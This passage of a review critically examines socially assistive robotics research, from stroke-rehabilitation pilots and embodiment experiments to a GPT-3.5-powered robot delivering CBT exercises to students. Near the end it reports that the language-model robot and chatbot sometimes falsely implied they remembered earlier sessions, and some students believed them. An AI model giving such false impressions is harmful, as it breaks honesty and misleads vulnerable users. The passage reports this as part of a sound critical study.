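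The laboratory's other reports on the robot are more cautious. In *Hands-off assistive robotics for post-stroke arm rehabilitation*, Eriksson, Mataric and Winstein (2005) reported that patients liked the approach and responded well to more active, animated behaviour from the robot. In *Encouraging Physical Therapy Compliance with a Hands-Off Mobile Robot*, Kirby and Mataric (2006) concluded from another pilot that a robot's presence and behaviour can influence how well people comply with their therapy.

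Matarić and colleagues also argued that the robot's novelty did not explain their results. They thought an hour was long enough for the novelty to wear off, and some participants kept exercising after the experiment ended, though nobody collected data on that extra exercise. But an hour is short compared with a treatment that lasts weeks, and the paper cites a study in which people's involvement with a social robot declined over several weeks.

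The robot's sensor registered only the movement of the arm, not whether the hand was holding anything. One patient discovered this and made a game of fooling the robot by raising the arm without a magazine, so the researchers used the number of magazines on the shelf as the final check. Another participant led the robot out of the room and down a long corridor to see what it would do. Both were thoroughly engaged with the robot but were not doing the prescribed exercise, so a measure of engagement alone would have counted these episodes as successes.

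Wolf and colleagues had a similar problem checking whether patients wore the mitt at home. They compared each patient's diary with readings from a sensor and timer inside the mitt. In the few cases where the two disagreed, the researchers told the patient, and the later reports were accurate.

Wade and colleagues described their sample much more clearly, giving the age, time since stroke and score on a standard test of arm impairment for each of the seven stroke survivors they tested. They expected patients to prefer coaching that took account of their performance and wishes, but found no significant difference in preference between three coaching styles (p = 0.267). Style may still matter, because a test with seven people would probably detect only a large difference. But the result suggests that the preferences in the earlier pilot need a larger test before anyone designs a robot around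 them.

### Missing thresholds and outcomes

The taxonomy would not have exposed most of these weaknesses, because it describes a robot's design and use without setting any standard. It does not specify how much of any property a socially assistive robot needs. For example, a robot that plays one recorded sentence and a robot that holds a conversation both count as using speech.

The scheme also has no entry for outcomes, although the definition requires "measurable progress". "Physical therapy" names the task but leaves open whether success means more magazines on a shelf, more minutes of movement or better use of the arm at home. Wolf and colleagues' two main measures were a test of 15 timed tasks, such as lifting a can and turning a key in a lock, and an interview about everyday use of the arm. Over a year, the average time on the test fell from 19.3 to 9.3 seconds with constraint-induced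 therapy and from 24.0 to 17.7 seconds with usual care. Giving a robot's patients the same test before and after treatment would show whether they had recovered any use of the arm, which counting the magazines they shelve in an hour would not.

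## The research questions it set and what has been found

The short evaluation section of the 2005 paper raises most of the questions that researchers in the field have worked on since. Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked whether a robot that patients like also helps them recover, whether care staff can run it without an expert, and whether the job needs a robot at all. They also claimed that avoiding contact makes a robot much safer.

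Within two years these questions had become part of a wider research programme. In March 2007 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a three-day symposium on the field at Stanford. According to AAAI's *Multidisciplinary Collaboration for Socially Assistive Robotics* (2007), the organisers included Matarić, Illah Nourbakhsh and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who had both co-written the survey of socially interactive robots, and François Michaud, who had built robots for autistic children. They wanted engineers, health scientists, psychologists and others to work together on how to design experiments. Feil-Seifer and Matarić had left the role of embodiment open, but the symposium announcement listed a robot's physical embodiment among the things that "play key roles in its assistive effectiveness".

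In *Socially assistive robotics*, Tapus, Matarić and Scassellati (2007) grouped the field's problems under six headings: embodiment, personality, empathy, engagement, adaptation and transfer. They did not give a separate heading to the problem of running a robot without an expert. They pointed out that a robot has to suit both a whole population, such as stroke patients, and the particular needs of each person in it.

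In October 2007, Feil-Seifer, Skinner and Matarić published *Benchmarks for evaluating socially assistive robotics*. They proposed measures of success from psychology, anthropology, medicine and human-robot interaction, and wanted researchers to consider a robot's effect on the broader population as well as on its user. The 2005 paper describes these robots as "serving many masters", which is one reason to want so many measures. The patient, the carers and the treatment may all require different things of the robot.

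### Acceptance and recovery

Physiotherapy is the best place to look for "measurable progress", since it was the 2005 paper's main example and therapists already have tests to measure such progress. In *Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy*, He, Farlie and Carreno-Medrano (2025) searched for studies from 2005 to November 2023 in which patients used these robots. They narrowed 9,208 records to 13 studies.

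Most of the 13 studies examined whether patients accepted the robot, and patients generally did. Seven reported neither clinical outcomes nor measures of performance or function, even though the reviewers had excluded papers that evaluated only users' perceptions. Only five studies had a control group.

Three studies had both a control group and a measure of physical results, and one of these compared children with two kinds of spinal cord injury who all trained with the robot. It can show which children benefited but not whether the robot was the reason. The other two compared patients with and without a robot:

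- In Spain, eight children with cerebral palsy or an arm weakened by a birth injury had either conventional therapy or sessions with NAO, a small humanoid. The robot group's motor skills improved slightly, and the researchers detected no improvement in the other group.
- In France, a randomised trial gave 27 adults with low back pain three weeks of stretching sessions, 15 of them with a robot. The robot did not improve adherence to the exercises.

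Eight children are too few to establish a benefit. The French result matters because a robot coach should help most with adherence. Other studies in the review did report better motivation or adherence, but one followed a single heart patient and another tested each child in a single session. In that session, a robot instructor raised the children's initial motivation, but so did music, which is much cheaper.

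The review also gives some idea of which "masters" the designers consulted. Physiotherapists or other health professionals helped design the robot or the treatment in seven of the 13 studies, but patients did so in only two.

### Running without an expert

Feil-Seifer and Matarić set a demanding standard for autonomy. Ideally, existing caregivers should be able to start, stop and configure the robot with little effort or training, and it should fit in with their changing routines.

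Researchers have often avoided the problem by using a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person, usually hidden, controls some or all of what the robot does. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) reviews 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023. In 48 of them (68.6%) the robot was fully autonomous. In 12 (17.1%) a person controlled some of its sensing or actions, and in 10 (14.3%) all of them.

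These figures probably make the field look more autonomous than it is. The reviewers acknowledge that searching for papers that mentioned machine learning or artificial intelligence favoured autonomous systems. They also counted a robot as fully autonomous if no human intervened during the session, even if it recited a fixed script whatever the user did. Of the studies whose robots used speech or sounds, 43.4% did not use audio input, which some researchers attributed to inaccurate speech recognition. None of the autonomous robots could hold a truly open-ended conversation, though most of these studies were done too early to use large language models.

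A robot that is autonomous during a session can still need an expert before and after it. Ten of the 13 physiotherapy studies did not specifically describe how the robot was operated. Three mentioned technical support. In one, a clinician had to replace a faulty tag reader, and in another, an engineer had to restart the system after the battery ran down. A hospital ward could handle either problem once, but perhaps not every week. About two-thirds of the studies in the autonomy review had only a single session and none lasted longer than a year, so they provide little evidence on whether a robot can adapt to a ward's changing routines.

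### A robot or a computer

Feil-Seifer and Matarić themselves raised the objection that if a robot does not touch anyone, a computer might do the same job for less money. They answered that people readily attribute goals and intentions to even the simplest moving machine. They believed that a body helps to engage people, but admitted that nobody had yet worked out how this translates into measurable results in therapy or learning.

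Their laboratory began with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes between three pegs. A robot coached the player, caught illegal moves and explained how to put them right. Wainer, Feil-seifer and colleagues (2006), in *The role of physical embodiment in human-robot interaction*, compared three versions of the coach:

- a robot on the table in front of the player;
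- a robot in another room, which the player saw on a screen over a live video link;
- a three-dimensional simulation of the robot, with the same screen and sound.

Comparing responses to the robot on the table and the robot on the video link shows the effect of sharing a room with it, while comparing the video link with the simulation shows whether it matters that the robot is real. Matarić and colleagues report that players found the robot on the table the most watchful and enjoyable, and responded more enthusiastically to the video than to the simulation. In a follow-up, Wainer, Feil-Seifer and Shell tested 21 people, including some roboticists, who as a group rated the physical robot as more attentive and more helpful.

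These ratings support the idea that a robot's body engages people, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps them do anything better. The pilot was poorly suited to testing that, because a puzzle with three rings takes only seven moves, which left a coach little room to improve anyone's play. The players soon got bored and broke the rules on purpose to see how the robot would react.

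Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of embodiment published between 2003 and 2017. They write that earlier work suggests a physical body can make social interactions more engaging and enjoyable. Two of the four papers they cite for this are the laboratory's own Tower of Hanoi studies, so the support is only partly independent. The 2005 question was also about results in therapy and learning rather than engagement and enjoyment.

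The result also depends on the kind of computer the robot is compared with. Deng and colleagues note that characters on a screen can also use gestures and facial expressions, which help keep people engaged. A robot that does better than a page of text might do no better than a well-animated character.

For stroke, the closest test of the 2005 question is a randomised trial in Israel that He and colleagues include in their review. Twenty-four patients practised reaching for everyday objects such as cups, jars and keys in 15 sessions over five to seven weeks, 11 with the robot Pepper and 13 with a computer. According to the review, long-term training with the robot was feasible and patients accepted it. He and colleagues list no clinical, performance or functional measure for the trial, so their review does not show which group regained more use of the arm.

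### Therapy exercises in student residences

The most informative comparison comes from mental health. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, and therapists often set written exercises to do at home. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026), a study from Matarić's laboratory, compared three ways of giving university students these exercises. Some students worked with Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover, and others with a text chatbot, both running on GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. The rest filled in ordinary worksheets on a web page.

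The study lasted 15 days. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight and optional for the last seven. All the students typed their answers, partly because none of the seven speech recognition packages the researchers tried worked well with the students' range of accents. Of the 42 students who started, 38 finished.

| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
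| Distress score, day 1 to day 15 | 67.4 to 58.6 | No significant change from 53.5 | 64.1 to 46.3 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.60 | – | 1.22 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Optional days used, on average | 2.1 of 7 | 3.7 of 7 | 1.1 of 7 |

The distress scores come from a 45-item questionnaire that therapists use to track patients' progress. Distress fell most with the worksheets, less with the robot, and not significantly with the chatbot.

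In *Personalizing Interactions*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Matarić described a study in college dorms that compared a chatbot with a robot running the same therapy. She said that "only the students who used the robot measurably reduced their psychiatric distress". This is true of those two groups, but it leaves out the students who used worksheets, whose distress fell about twice as much as the robot users' did. She also said there was very clear evidence that a physical body is fundamental to improving both engagement and outcomes. The evidence on engagement is fairly good, but this study does not support so strong a claim about outcomes.

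Even the robot's advantage over the chatbot is uncertain. Kian and colleagues compared each group's distress with its own starting point, but when one small group improves significantly and another does not, the two may still not differ significantly from each other. The chatbot group's distress fell by about 2 points on average (95% confidence interval: a rise of 11 to a fall of 15), a range that includes the robot group's average fall of 9. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the robot's advantage at about 7 points with a standard error of about 7, so it could well be due to chance. The worksheets' advantage over the robot, about 10 points with a standard error of about 6, isn't conclusive either. The chatbot users also began with the lowest average distress, which left them less room to improve.

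The anxiety results look better for the robot, but they have a similar problem. On the first day, robot users were much more anxious before the session than chatbot users (66.4 against 46.8), and several said later that the robot had made them nervous. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have caused some of the anxiety that the exercise then relieved. When they adjusted for each student's anxiety beforehand, robot users' anxiety at the end of sessions was 6.3 points lower than worksheet users', and chatbot users' was 6.7 points lower. If the robot's body made a difference, the robot should have done better than the chatbot, so the benefit during a session seems to come from the conversation.

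Another difference was that the robot read its replies aloud while the chatbot only displayed text, so a talking chatbot might have done as well as the robot. Kian and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest a chatbot with a voice or an animated character as a further control.

The interviews favour the robot more clearly. One chatbot user complained that "there is nobody there", while a robot user compared Blossom to a friend or a pet. Robot users were less critical of the language model's faults, even though both groups used the same model. Some said that seeing the robot on the desk reminded them to do the exercises. But the chatbot group did the most optional exercises, although the differences between groups were not significant.

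Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analysed what 26 students wrote to a robot or a chatbot. From the first day to the last, the share of replies that disclosed a good deal of opinion or emotion rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. The share showing active engagement with the exercise also rose with the robot, from 84% to 90%, and fell with the chatbot, from 79% to 69%.

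This analysis probably covers the same students as the larger study, since the group sizes (14 and 12), robot, language model, schedule and payment all match. It is therefore almost certainly not independent support for the robot. It does suggest that people open up more to a robot over time, but opening up may not be what reduces distress, since the worksheet users improved the most and had nobody to open up to.

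Kian and colleagues call the 38-student study exploratory and ask for large, long-term trials to confirm its results. The main limit on the study's size was the number of robots, since the laboratory had only 15. Blossom is cheap for a robot, at about $350 plus $100 for a small computer to run it, but a chatbot needs no extra hardware. In the interview, Matarić recalled an elderly participant in an earlier study who thought the robot was cute but asked why it couldn't do as many things as an iPad.

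### Risks that remain without contact

The 2005 paper's safety argument was about physical contact, and two years later Matarić and colleagues wrote that avoiding contact removes most of the safety concern. This is surely right for injuries caused by a robot's motors, but a robot coach that never touches a patient can still encourage the patient to do something dangerous. In one of the physiotherapy studies, a robot accompanied a heart attack patient during treadmill sessions. It asked how hard the exercise felt and gave a warning if the patient's heart rate rose too high, and medical staff stayed in the room in case of an emergency.

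Other risks come from the social interaction itself. Matarić and colleagues recognised in 2007 that a robot that spends many hours a day with a patient for several months raises problems of authority and attachment. Deng and colleagues add that an engaging robot may influence people in undesirable ways, raise false expectations or make them feel deceived, and that taking it away may cause grief and anxiety. The work they cite on grief and anxiety dates from 1975, before socially assistive robots existed, so their claim is a reasonable inference and not a finding about these robots. Kian and colleagues last measured distress on day 15, too early to show how students felt after the study ended.

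Deception is easier to document. In the autonomy review, someone other than the user operated the robot in 14 studies. Users knew this beforehand in only two of them, and in both the robot's screen showed the operator's face. A patient may therefore confide in a robot without knowing that a stranger is listening. Language models create a different false impression. In the student study, both the robot and the chatbot sometimes implied that they remembered earlier sessions, although they could not, and some students believed them.

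The precautions in that study suggest that a robot that only talks can still be hard to test. Kian and colleagues excluded students with moderately severe or severe depression because they thought an untested system would put those students at unnecessary risk. They used GPT-3.5 a second time to check every reply for harmful advice before the student saw it, and each session ended with a university helpline number. Even so, some students in both the robot and chatbot groups felt worse after dwelling on their problems.

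In the interview, Matarić said she worries that intelligent agents could leave vulnerable people even more isolated, because others will tell them to rely on the agent. She wants these machines to connect people with each other. Blossom did this at least once, when it advised a student to talk to people who really cared and the student went to a best friend about problems they had been putting off.
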